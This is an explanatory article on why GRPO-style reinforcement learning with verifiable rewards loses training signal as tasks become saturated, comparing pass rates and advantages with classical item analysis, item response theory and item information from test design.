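# Keeping reward signals informative as models reach the ceiling of their training tasks

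## What happens to the reward when a model can solve its training tasks?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as an equation with a known solution or a function that has to pass a set of tests. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes attempts like the correct ones more likely. Nobody has to write example solutions. DeepSeek-R1, one of the first widely known reasoning models, was trained this way, and developers now use the method mainly for mathematics, programming and other multi-step work.

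The method compares repeated attempts by one model at one problem, so once nearly all of them are correct, it has almost no differences to learn from. Similarly, when an exam is so easy that everyone gets full marks, the marks can't be used to tell who knows more. Psychometricians, who study how to measure ability with tests, call this loss of distinctions at the top of the scale a ceiling effect and have worked on it for decades. How much of their work is useful here depends on what exactly goes wrong inside the training loop.

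### One step of training

A *task* is one training problem and the checker that grades answers to it, and the *task pool* is the set of tasks a training run draws from. The *policy* is the model being trained, in its current state. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task by the policy, from the first word of reasoning to the final answer. One of the most widely used training algorithms is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A step of GRPO runs as follows.

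1. The trainer draws a batch of tasks from the pool.
2. The policy produces a group of G rollouts for each task. It picks its words partly at random, so the rollouts differ. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per task; many later experiments use 8 or 16.
3. The checker gives each rollout a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (*DeepSeekMath* itself used a learned scoring model here.)
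4. GRPO converts each reward into an *advantage*: it subtracts the average reward of the group and divides by the group's standard deviation.
5. The update raises the probability of every word in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for rollouts with a negative one. The next batch of rollouts comes from the changed policy.

The problem starts at step 4. The older algorithm PPO trains a second model, often about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO drops that model and uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a great deal of memory and computation. But this means that only differences in reward within a group affect training.

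In a group of eight rollouts with six correct, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73. The advantages of the two failures have the same total size as those of the six successes, and the update moves the policy toward the successes and away from the failures.

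Now suppose all eight rollouts are correct. Every reward equals the average of 1 and the standard deviation is 0, so the formula gives 0/0. Standard implementations then set the advantage to 0, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. Others add a tiny constant to the denominator, which also makes the advantage 0. Either way, the reward contributes nothing to the policy update. The same happens when all eight are wrong, because every reward equals the average of 0. Both kinds of group are called *zero-variance groups*.

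### How often a group carries no signal

The *pass rate* p of a task is the probability that the current policy solves it in one rollout. If the rollouts are independent, the chance that all G succeed is p multiplied by itself G times, or p^G, and the chance that all G fail is (1 − p)^G. The two cannot happen together, so the chance of a zero-variance group is their sum:

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate p | Zero-variance groups, G = 8 | Zero-variance groups, G = 16 |
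|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 43.0% | 18.5% |
| 0.95 | 66.3% | 44.0% |
| 0.99 | 92.3% | 85.1% |
| 0.999 | 99.2% | 98.4% |

Swapping p and 1 − p leaves the sum unchanged, so the row for 0.95 is also the row for 0.05. The share of wasted groups stays fairly low over a wide middle range of pass rates and rises steeply towards either end. In *DRIFT*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted at least 80% of their groups of eight to contain both right and wrong answers, which requires a pass rate between about 0.18 and 0.82. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) reports that half of all groups of eight are useless at a pass rate of 0.083. By symmetry, the same is true at 0.917, so a model that solves a task eleven times in twelve already wastes about half its groups on that task.

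Larger groups help only modestly. Doubling the group size G squares the dominant term, the probability that every rollout passes. At a pass rate of 0.95, this lowers it from 66% to 44%, but it also doubles the number of rollouts. At a pass rate of 0.99, a trainer needs 69 rollouts for an even chance of seeing at least one failure, and at 0.999 it needs nearly 700.

A *saturated task* is one whose pass rate under the current policy is close to 1, with the exact threshold set by convention. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, use 15/16 because they sample 16 rollouts per task, and 15/16 is the highest pass rate at which a group contains at least one failure on average. Even at that rate, about 36% of groups contain no failures. Saturation depends on the policy, since a smaller model may be unable to solve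 the same task. It describes the task's underlying pass rate, whereas a zero-variance group is a single event. A task with a pass rate of 0.9 is not saturated by the 15/16 rule, yet it produces a perfect group of eight 43% of the time, so one perfect group is rather weak evidence that the policy has mastered the task.

When a nearly perfect group contains a failure, GRPO gives that failure a large negative advantage. With seven of eight responses correct, the failure gets an advantage of −2.65 and each success gets +0.38. But such groups are rare, and the average size of the update still shrinks as the variance of the rewards falls.

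### Why the solved end grows

The formula gives the same value at both ends of the pass-rate range, but training affects them differently. A task that the policy never solves contributes no reward signal of its own, so its pass rate stays at zero until progress on other tasks carries over. A task in the middle does contribute, and every successful update raises its pass rate. So tasks leave the useful range mainly by becoming too easy, and in a fixed pool the only replacements are tasks the policy used to fail and has begun to solve.

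Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Composition-RL* when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, on 12,000 competition-style mathematics tasks from the MATH collection. The share of tasks with only correct rollouts rose from near zero to over 50% within the first 50 steps, then settled around 75%. At step 250, about 5% of tasks had only wrong rollouts. Xu and colleagues estimate that roughly 3,000 useful tasks remained; also subtracting the all-wrong tasks would leave about 2,400.

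A model may also be able to solve most of its training tasks before training begins. Kim and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small model by current standards, 128 times on each of 7,500 MATH training tasks. It solved 2,455 of them every time and another 2,147 at least 121 times, so more than three fifths of the pool was already saturated. Yang, Wang and colleagues point out in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) that stronger models make more of the existing data useless in this way, and that good replacements are expensive because someone has to write hard problems and check the answers.

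Whether more signal is lost to tasks the model always solves or to tasks it always fails depends on how hard the task pool is for the model. In the runs reported in *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), more than 35% of tasks had no correct rollout. The combined loss can be large in either case. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports zero-variance groups in 59% of the steps of one run on MATH.

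Losing the training signal does little harm on a task the policy always solves, but it leaves the policy stuck on a task it always fails. Aphale and Liu describe a coding model whose pass rate fell from 0.085 to 0.020 between steps 50 and 200 of GRPO training. At 0.020, about 85% of groups of eight attempts have no correct answer, so the reward could do very little to help the model recover.

### What still moves the model

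The original GRPO objective combines the reward with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and *DeepSeekMath* gave it a weight of 0.04. *ExTra* (2026) proves that when all rewards in a group are equal, the reward-driven part of the gradient is exactly zero and only this penalty remains. Training on a saturated task therefore pulls the policy weakly back toward the less trained reference model.

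Many later recipes omit the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an influential open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes it on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. Without the penalty, a zero-variance group contributes nothing to the gradient. The weights may still shift a little, because optimizers carry momentum from earlier gradients and often shrink all weights slightly at each step. Aphale and Liu, who also trained without the penalty, suggest that this leftover motion partly explains why their stalled model got worse instead of staying the same.

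Kim and colleagues tested how much a model learns from saturated tasks by training it on the 2,147 tasks that it had solved in at least 121, but not all, of 128 attempts. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose only from 40.6 to 40.7. Training on the same number of tasks with pass rates around one half raised the average to 44.0, but those tasks came from a harder collection, so pass rate may not explain the whole gap.

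Yang and colleagues got more mixed results when they used ordinary GRPO to train only on MATH tasks that the starting model had solved eight times out of eight. Qwen3-1.7B's average score over eight benchmarks rose only from 28.2 to 28.9, but the larger Qwen3-4B's rose from 35.8 to 38.7, a large gain from tasks expected to provide no training signal. This is probably partly because many tasks with pass rates around 0.9 pass a screen of eight rollouts and later produce mixed groups. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the tasks in Kim and colleagues' experiment also produced occasional failures, and their model learned almost nothing from them.

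### What the waste costs

A zero-variance group takes as long to generate as any other, and generation is usually the slowest part of the training loop. The policy generates its rollouts one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it has to generate new ones after each update because the old ones came from an earlier version of the policy. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) collect earlier measurements that put rollouts at roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time of a training step. Their own figures are lower, 49% and 58%, partly because their rollouts were shorter.

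Solved tasks also make the update noisier. *DAPO* uses batches of 512 tasks with 16 rollouts each. If all 16 rollouts are correct on three quarters of those tasks, 6,144 of the 8,192 rollouts contribute nothing. The update then averages over only 128 tasks, which makes it about twice as noisy. *DAPO* reports that the number of tasks with all-correct rollouts kept rising during its own training, and the effective batch kept shrinking.

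The trainer can draw extra tasks until the batch is full of mixed groups. If a fraction f of groups is useless, this takes 1/(1 − f) times as many tasks, as Zhang and colleagues work out for the all-wrong case. With 75% of groups all correct and 5% all wrong, f is 0.8 and the factor is five. *DAPO* argues that this need not slow training much, since a synchronized system has to wait for the few longest rollouts anyway. In measurements by *EfficientRollout* (2026) on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, half the rollouts finished within 10 seconds and the last took about 123. Extra rollouts can fill some of that idle time, but they still use computing power, even when their groups are thrown out.

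Not generating those groups at all would take far less compute, but that requires knowing each task's pass rate in advance. The obvious way to measure a pass rate is to run rollouts, which use the compute that skipping the groups was meant to save. Eight or sixteen rollouts give only a rough estimate, and the true rate changes with every update. The trainer therefore needs a way to identify the tasks that the current policy can still learn from without running new rollouts each time. An examiner choosing questions for a candidate of unknown ability has much the same problem.

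## How do test designers measure whether a question is informative?

Test designers measure how useful a question, or *item*, is by giving it to a group of people and seeing who gets it right. An item is useful if stronger test takers tend to get it right and weaker ones tend to get it wrong. Two established methods quantify this. Classical item analysis needs only a table of right and wrong answers and some arithmetic. Item response theory (IRT) came later and needs more data, but it can also predict how much an item will reveal about a test taker of any given ability.

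### Classical item analysis

The simplest statistic is the proportion of test takers who answer an item correctly. Test designers call this proportion the item's difficulty, written p, even though a high value means an easy item. It is like the pass rate of a training task, except that it comes from many people answering once each rather than one policy making repeated attempts.

The proportion alone doesn't show who answered correctly, so testers can use the upper-lower discrimination index. They rank the takers by total score, select one group from the top and one from the bottom, and subtract the bottom group's proportion correct on the question from the top group's. If 90% of the top group and 40% of the bottom group answer correctly, the index is 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. ExamSoft's *Psychometrics 101* uses the top and bottom 27% of takers, while a University of Delaware guide for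 teachers calculates the index by hand with a total of 20 students in the two groups.

Very easy items can't have a high discrimination index. If 95% of test takers get an item right, the index is at most 0.19, because even if everyone who gets it wrong is in the bottom 27% of scorers, they make up only 5/27 of that group. If 99% get it right, the limit is 0.04.

The item-total correlation is the ordinary correlation between takers' scores on the item (0 or 1) and their total scores on the test. It uses every taker instead of just the highest and lowest scorers. The University of Washington's *Understanding Item Analyses* leaves the item out of the total, since otherwise the item would partly correlate with itself. According to the guide, a correlation above 0.30 is good, one below 0.10 is poor, and values seldom exceed 0.50. Calculating the correlation involves dividing by the standard deviation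 of the item scores, so when everybody gets the item right, the result is 0/0, as with the GRPO advantage of a group with only correct rollouts.

For the best discrimination, the guide recommends items a little easier than the midpoint between guessing and a perfect score. With five answer options, guessing gives 20%, so the midpoint is 60%, and the guide recommends 70%. For true-false questions, it recommends 85%. It also warns against discarding every item with a low discrimination index, because a test may need some very easy or very hard items to cover its subject.

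Both kinds of statistic depend on who takes the test. In *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory and Their Applications*, Hambleton and Jones (1993) consider this the most important limitation of the classical approach. An item that 27% of a weak class gets right may look easy in a strong class, where 88% do. Discrimination also comes out higher in a mixed group than in a uniform one. So statistics from one class are a poor guide to a much stronger class. Test designers still use these statistics because they are simple and need only a few hundred takers.

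### A curve for each item

IRT replaces the single proportion with a curve that gives the chance of a correct answer at every level of ability. It separates ability from test score, a distinction Lord (1952) argued for in *A Theory of Test Scores*. The same person scores lower on a harder test but has the same ability. IRT represents that ability by a number θ (theta), which nobody can observe directly. The scale's zero and unit are conventions. Testers often set zero at the average of a reference population and make one unit its standard deviation, so that most people fall between −3 and 3.

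The simplest version is the one-parameter logistic model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here P(θ) is the probability that a test taker of ability θ answers correctly, e is the constant (about 2.718), and b is the item's *difficulty*, measured on the same scale as ability. When θ equals b, the exponent is zero and P is 1/2, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a taker has an even chance of answering correctly. Each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e. A taker one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a taker three units above it, 95%.

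The two-parameter model adds the item's *discrimination*, a:

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A larger a makes the curve steeper. Its slope at θ = b is a/4, and each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e^a. If a is 0, the curve is flat, so strong and weak takers do equally well. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, also describes the opposite extreme, where a grows without limit and the curve becomes a vertical step at b, so that everyone below b fails and everyone above it succeeds. Such an item would perfectly separate people just below b from people just above it, but could not distinguish among the people above.

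The three-parameter model, also in Birnbaum's chapter, allows for guessing:

P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The *guessing parameter* c is the floor of the curve, the chance that even a very weak taker gets the item right. *The Basics of Item Response Theory* (Baker, 2001) gives an example with a = 1.3, b = 1.5 and c = 0.2. A taker at ability −3 would have a 0.3% chance of getting this item right if c were 0, but has a 20.2% chance with c = 0.2. Adding c also changes the meaning of b, which now marks the ability where P is halfway between c and 1. Items that ask takers to write out an answer usually don't need c.

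The table shows what each parameter does to the chance of a correct answer.

| Item | θ = −2 | θ = 0 | θ = 2 | θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Harder: b = 2 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| More discriminating: a = 2 | 2% | 50% | 98% | 99.97% |
| With guessing: c = 0.25 | 34% | 62.5% | 91% | 99% |

Values of a from different books are not always comparable. Many texts, including Birnbaum's, multiply a by 1.7 inside the exponent, which brings the logistic curve within 0.01 of an older curve based on the normal distribution. The formulas here omit that factor.

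Psychometricians have disagreed about whether to include the slope parameter *a* at all. Wright (1977), in *Solving Measurement Problems with the Rasch Model*, objected that curves with different slopes cross, so that one item is harder for weak test takers and the other is harder for strong ones. The two items then have no single order of difficulty. Wright also argued that estimates of *a* tend to grow without limit, because the item that agrees best with the total score gets more weight in the total, which makes it agree even better, and the cycle repeats.

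Birnbaum had evidence that items do differ in discrimination, from five language tests and a sample of 3,805 people. The item-total correlations within each test had a standard deviation of 0.09 to 0.12, but sampling error alone would have produced only about 0.02. One practical way to prevent runaway estimates of discrimination is to set limits. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) kept the discrimination parameter *a* between 1/15 and 15.

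The classical and newer statistics are closely related. Lord (1980), in *Applications of Item Response Theory To Practical Testing Problems*, showed that without guessing, a rises with the item-total correlation, at least approximately, as Hambleton and Jones recount. The advantage of a and b is that they should be the same whichever group takes the test, provided the model fits. This is a strong condition, because the items have to measure a single ability, and a taker's answers have to be independent of each other once that ability is fixed, which psychometricians call *local independence*. Hambleton and Jones also say that over 500 test takers are generally needed.

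Discrimination is hard to judge by reading a question, though doing so would save a lot of work. In *Foundational ASSIST*, Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) gave four language models pairs of school mathematics problems with known statistics. The best model picked the harder problem 68.6% of the time. The best score for picking the more discriminating problem was 46.9%, slightly worse than chance. These were open models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

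### How much one answer reveals

With a curve for each item, testers can calculate how much a single answer narrows the estimate of a taker's ability. Take the two-parameter model, and let u be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The log-likelihood measures how well a given ability θ explains the answer:

u ln P + (1 − u) ln(1 − P)

Its derivative with respect to θ shows which way, and how strongly, the answer pushes the estimate. The logistic curve has slope aP(1 − P), and most of the terms cancel, which leaves

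a(u − P)

A right answer therefore raises the estimate by a(1 − P), and a wrong one lowers it by aP. If P is close to 1, a right answer hardly moves the estimate, because test-takers of almost any nearby ability would be expected to give it. A wrong answer would move the estimate a lot, but it almost never happens.

The *item information*, or Fisher information, is the variance of this push over the answers that the taker might give. Since u is 1 with probability P and 0 otherwise, its variance is P(1 − P), and multiplying u by a multiplies the variance by a². So

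I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

P(1 − P) equals 1/4 − (P − 1/2)², so it is largest when P is 1/2, which happens when ability equals difficulty. The information at that peak is a²/4, so doubling the discrimination quadruples it.

Information falls quickly away from the peak. For an item with a = 1, it is 0.25 when ability equals difficulty, 0.20 when they differ by one unit, 0.10 at two units and 0.05 at three. Wright concludes that an answer to an item within one unit of the taker's ability gives about twice as much information as an answer to an item more than two units away.

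Guessing lowers an item's information at every ability level, because a right answer might be luck. For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 1, Baker calculates that a guessing parameter of 0.2 cuts the information at θ = b from 0.56 to 0.375. The information also peaks at a slightly higher ability, which fits the classical advice to make multiple-choice items somewhat easier than the midpoint.

Item information adds up over a test. Under local independence the pushes from different items are independent, and the variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances. The standard error of the ability estimate is then

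SE(θ) = 1 / √(I₁(θ) + I₂(θ) + … + Iₙ(θ))

The smallest standard error that an unbiased estimate of ability can have is one divided by the square root of the test's information. This limit is called the Cramér–Rao bound, and estimates from long tests come close to it. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) uses it in testing language models. Ten items with discrimination a = 1 and difficulties exactly at the taker's ability give an information of 2.5 and a standard error of 0.63. A tester needs 45 such items to get the standard error down to 0.3.

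A test designer has to decide which test takers matter most. Ten items with discrimination a = 1 and difficulty 0 give an information of 2.5 at ability 0 and 0.18 at ability 4. If their difficulties are spread evenly from −2.25 to 2.25, the figures are 1.7 and 0.36. Lord (1952), in *The Relation of Test Score to the Ability Underlying the Test*, concluded that equally discriminating items measure any single level of ability best when their difficulties all match that level. A scholarship exam should therefore have most of its information near the cutoff, while a general exam needs a wider spread. *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes adaptive tests, which avoid much of this compromise by choosing each next item to suit the current estimate of the taker's ability.

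### The ceiling effect

One of Baker's examples is a ten-item test with difficulties between −0.4 and 0.4 and discriminations between 1.0 and 1.7. The table applies the formulas to that test at four abilities. (Baker gives the peak information as approximately 4.2, but adding up the ten items gives 4.50.)

| Ability | Expected score out of 10 | Chance of a perfect score | Test information | Standard error |
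|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 0.1% | 4.50 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 9.3 | 47% | 1.09 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 80% | 0.32 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 93% | 0.096 | 3.2 |

At ability 0, about two thirds of the estimates would fall within half a unit of the truth, which is decent for ten questions. At ability 4, the standard error is 3.2, more than the distance from an average person to an exceptional one. The test provides about 1/47 as much information there, so matching the precision at ability 0 would take about 470 similar questions. Even 3.2 understates the error for such a short test, because a perfect score sets no upper limit on the estimate.

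High discrimination doesn't help at this distance. The item with a = 1.7 gives the most information of the ten at ability 0, about 0.65. At ability 4 it gives 0.006, a third as much as the item with a = 1.1, because its steeper curve has flattened out near 1.

In IRT terms, a ceiling effect occurs when takers' abilities lie far above the difficulties of all the items. In the example, a taker at ability 4 scores perfectly 93% of the time and a taker at ability 5 does so 98% of the time, so a perfect score barely distinguishes them. The same ten items work well for a taker at ability 0. If the designer raised every difficulty by 4, the information at ability 4 would be 4.50, but the taker at ability 0 would fail nearly every item. The ceiling therefore depends on both the test and the taker. Wright compares testing to holding measuring sticks of different lengths against people to see which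 sticks they are taller than. If someone is taller than the longest stick, the sticks can't show by how much.

### From people to language models

Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) introduced IRT to language research in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*. They pointed out that items every system passes, or every system fails, give no useful information about the systems. They took 180 sentence pairs from a collection where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Nearly a thousand online workers labeled each pair. The researchers then removed pairs that were unsuitable, didn't fit the IRT model or had nearly flat curves, which left 124.

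They used these items to compare a neural network with the workers. On the easier set of pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, the network's accuracy was 96.5%, but its estimated ability was −0.133, slightly below the average worker's, because the pairs were so easy that average workers also got nearly all of them right. On a harder set of contradictions, the network's accuracy was 78.9%, but its estimated ability was 1.777, higher than that of 96% of the workers.

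The estimate of −0.133 is rough for the same reason. Every retained item in that set had a difficulty of about −1.9 or lower, and by the information formula, such an item can provide at most about 0.12 units of information at ability 0, whatever its discrimination. The set started with 30 pairs, so the uncertainty is at least around half a standard deviation, which is too large to tell whether the network was above or below average.

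Land and Bikel collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 benchmark items. Before fitting their curves, they dropped 1,685 items (8%) because all the generative models had given the same answer, usually the correct one. Wright's method for people also begins by deleting items that everyone gets right or everyone gets wrong, since such answers can't determine how difficult an item is. Hambleton and Jones recommend 500 test takers, so with only 114 models, the parameters of individual remaining items are probably imprecise.

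Whether a benchmark is too easy also depends on which models it has to separate. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, define *ceiling saturation* as the best two or three models scoring around 95% or more, and *discriminative saturation* as most models scoring above 90%. They argue that only the second makes a benchmark obsolete, just as a school exam is still useful if a few students get everything right. That is reasonable for ranking many models, but a training run uses the tasks on only one. If the policy being trained is among the top few, it doesn't benefit from tasks that only separate weaker models.

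## Is the most informative test question also the most useful training task?

An examiner learns the most about a test-taker's ability from questions the test-taker has an even chance of answering correctly. Several training methods choose tasks on the similar assumption that a policy learns the most from tasks it solves half the time. For right-or-wrong rewards, the mathematics of the two situations is almost the same. But testing is meant to measure ability and training to improve it, so the best task for one may not be the best for the other.

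### Advantages and item information

If a task has pass rate p and the group of rollouts is large, the group's average reward is close to p. If GRPO only subtracted this average, a rollout with reward r (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) would get an advantage of about r − p. In the one-parameter model, a test answer u (1 if right, 0 if wrong) pushes the estimate of ability by u − P, where P is the predicted probability of a right answer. So a rollout's advantage has the same form as the push from a test answer.

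To get the average size of the advantages, ignore their signs. A share p of the rollouts have advantages of size 1 − p, and a share 1 − p have advantages of size p, which gives

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is twice the item information of the one-parameter model, p(1 − p). GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(p(1 − p)), and then the average size becomes

2p(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p))

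or twice the square root of the item information. Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026), in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, prove an equivalent result for rewards of +1 and −1. Both expressions peak at a pass rate of one half and reach zero at either end, but the square root falls more slowly.

| Pass rate p | Item information | Mean advantage size, no division | Mean advantage size, with division | With division, averaged over real groups of 16 |
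|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.095 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The last column differs from the one before it because a real group of 16 often contains no failures when p is high, and such a group contributes nothing. At a pass rate of 0.99, the formula gives 0.20, but the average over real groups is 0.07. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore helps less near the ceiling than the formula predicts. A task at 0.99 gets about 8% as much advantage as a task at 0.5 with the division, and about 4% as much without it.

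An update depends on more than advantages, because each advantage multiplies a gradient, the direction in which the weights would change to make that rollout more likely. Jiang and colleagues show that if these gradients never exceed some size M, the whole gradient for a task is at most M times the standard deviation of its rewards. It can be smaller, because gradients from different rollouts can be small or cancel. *DUMP*, a method for dividing training time among several sets of tasks, relies more heavily on advantages, using their size as a sign of how much a model can still gain from each set.

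### Fifteen successes and one failure

When a policy solves a task in 15 of 16 rollouts, the average reward is 0.9375 and the standard deviation is 0.242. The failure gets an advantage of −0.9375 / 0.242 = −3.87, and each success gets 0.0625 / 0.242 = +0.26. (Some programs divide by 15 instead of 16 when computing the standard deviation, which gives −3.75 and +0.25.) In a group with eight successes and eight failures, every advantage is +1 or −1, so the single failure has almost four times the weight of any rollout in the balanced group.

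Whether the lopsided group teaches as much as the balanced one depends on how the gradients combine. The absolute values of its advantages sum to 7.7, against 16 for the balanced group. If all the successes pull the weights one way and all the failures pull them the other way, the update scales with these totals, and the lopsided group moves the policy about half as far. But if the rollouts pull in unrelated directions, their gradients partly cancel, and the length of the update depends on the sum of the squared advantages, which is 16 for both groups. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this sum the same for every group of this size with mixed rewards, so by this measure no pass rate is better than another, except that zero-variance groups are more common at pass rates near 0 or 1.

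The update from the lopsided group also depends heavily on one rollout. If that rollout contains an instructive mistake, the update pushes the policy strongly away from it, but the rollout may instead be a correct answer that the checker rejected. Suppose a policy solves a task 99% of the time and the checker wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers. Then about half of the rollouts marked as failures are correct, and GRPO penalizes them as strongly as real failures. At a pass rate of 0.5, with the same checker, only about one in a hundred rollouts marked as failures would be correct.

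### An upper bound on one update

*Staying in the Sweet Spot* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on how much a single update can achieve, and uses it to justify SEELE, a method that adds hints to hard tasks so that the policy solves them about half the time. The analysis uses a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

1. The loss is minus the expected advantage, plus β times the KL divergence from the policy before the update. The weight β sets the price of moving away from that policy.
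2. If the weights change by a small amount d, the pass rate rises by about gᵀd, where g is the gradient of the pass rate. The penalty rises by about (β/2)dᵀFd. Here F is the policy's Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly changes in the weights alter the probabilities of its rollouts.
3. The step that best balances the gain against the penalty is d = F⁻¹g/β. It lowers the loss by gᵀF⁻¹g / (2β).
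4. The reward of a single rollout is an unbiased estimate of the pass rate, with variance p(1 − p). By the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimate of the pass rate can have a variance below gᵀF⁻¹g. So gᵀF⁻¹g is at most p(1 − p).

Putting steps 3 and 4 together gives

decrease in loss ≤ p(1 − p) / (2β)

Li and colleagues use the bound in the opposite direction from psychometricians. They start from the known variance of the reward and derive a limit on how much an update can gain.

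The limit is highest at a pass rate of 0.5, but a policy may fall far short of it. To reach it, the policy would need a weight change that makes all correct rollouts more likely by one common factor and all wrong ones less likely by another. A language model uses the same weights for everything it writes, so it usually can't do this exactly. Two tasks with a pass rate of 0.5 could therefore have the same limit but very different actual gains.

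The bound is also loose. Li and colleagues train with β = 0.001, which limits the fall in loss to 125 at a pass rate of 0.5 and to about 5 at 0.99. But the loss cannot fall by more than the pass rate can rise, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. With this β, the bound is tighter than the obvious limit of 1 − p only when the pass rate p is below 0.002. Recipes that drop the KL penalty have β = 0, and then there is no bound. Li and colleagues extend the analysis to several clipped updates on the same rollouts, but they still assume that the policy stays close to where it started. The result is best read as a reason to expect small gains at pass rates near 0 and 1 when updates are small, and it gives little reason to prefer a pass rate of 0.5 to one of 0.3.

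### A lower bound on the distance to the best policy

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound from below. They start from the policy that would be optimal for a task if training maximized the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. This optimal policy has a simple form: it multiplies the probability of each correct rollout by e^(1/β) and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimal one is exactly

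ln(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β

Bae and colleagues state that this divergence is always at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), which again peaks at one half. But in their proof they assume that 1/β is much smaller than 1 and drop the terms that are negligible in that case. For ordinary values of β the inequality can fail. With β = 1 and p = 0.5, the exact divergence is 0.120, slightly below the supposed lower bound of 0.125. With β = 0.04, the weight that *DeepSeekMath* used, the divergence at p = 0.5 is 11.8, far below the supposed bound of 78.

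The peak also moves when β is small, and the exact divergence is then largest at a pass rate close to β. With β = 0.04, it reaches 20.8 at a pass rate of 0.04, almost twice its value at a pass rate of 0.5. This makes sense because a policy that rarely solves a task has to change a lot before it always solves it.

Even where the bound holds, it describes how far the policy is from the optimum, and a policy that is far away doesn't necessarily improve quickly. A task with a pass rate of 0.04 leaves a lot to learn, but about 72% of groups of eight rollouts contain no success. Li and colleagues' bound covers a single update, so the two results can't be combined to estimate either quantity. Both suggest that a pass rate of 0.5 is a sensible target, but neither proves that training on tasks at that rate improves a policy the most.

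### What the pass rate leaves out

An examiner assumes that a test-taker's ability stays the same throughout the test, but training is supposed to change the policy's ability, which affects the value of a task. Tasks with pass rates of 0.3 and 0.7 have the same item information, 0.21. As the policy improves, though, the first task's pass rate moves toward 0.5 and the second's moves away from it. The first can also gain 0.7 in pass rate and the second only 0.3. If a trainer plans to reuse tasks over many steps, the best starting pass rate is therefore probably somewhat below 0.5, provided the policy succeeds often enough to produce mixed groups.

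Another difference is discrimination, a. Item information in the two-parameter model is a²p(1 − p), but a can't be estimated from one policy's pass rate. Suppose the policy's skill were a single number θ, as in IRT, and pass rates followed the two-parameter curve. Without the division by the standard deviation, a task's average push on θ would be proportional to the slope of its curve, ap(1 − p). With the division, it would be proportional to a√(p(1 − p)), the square root of the item information. So in this simplified setting the analogy between testing and training holds very well, but only if discrimination is included.

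A trainer who looks only at pass rates can easily pick the worse task. A task with a = 2 and a pass rate of 0.8 has a slope of 0.32, while one with a = 0.5 and the "ideal" pass rate of 0.5 has a slope of 0.125. In this model, the first task gives more than twice the training signal. An extreme case is a true-false question that the policy answers by guessing at random. The pass rate is 0.5, so the advantages are as large as they can be, and GRPO would keep reinforcing lucky guesses until the policy had memorized the answer. A test designer would discard the question because its curve is flat.

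Estimating the slope requires pass rates at two or more skill levels, for example from several models or from checkpoints of the same run. Even then, high discrimination shows only that models good at other tasks tend to solve this one. Practicing the task may not make a model better at the others.

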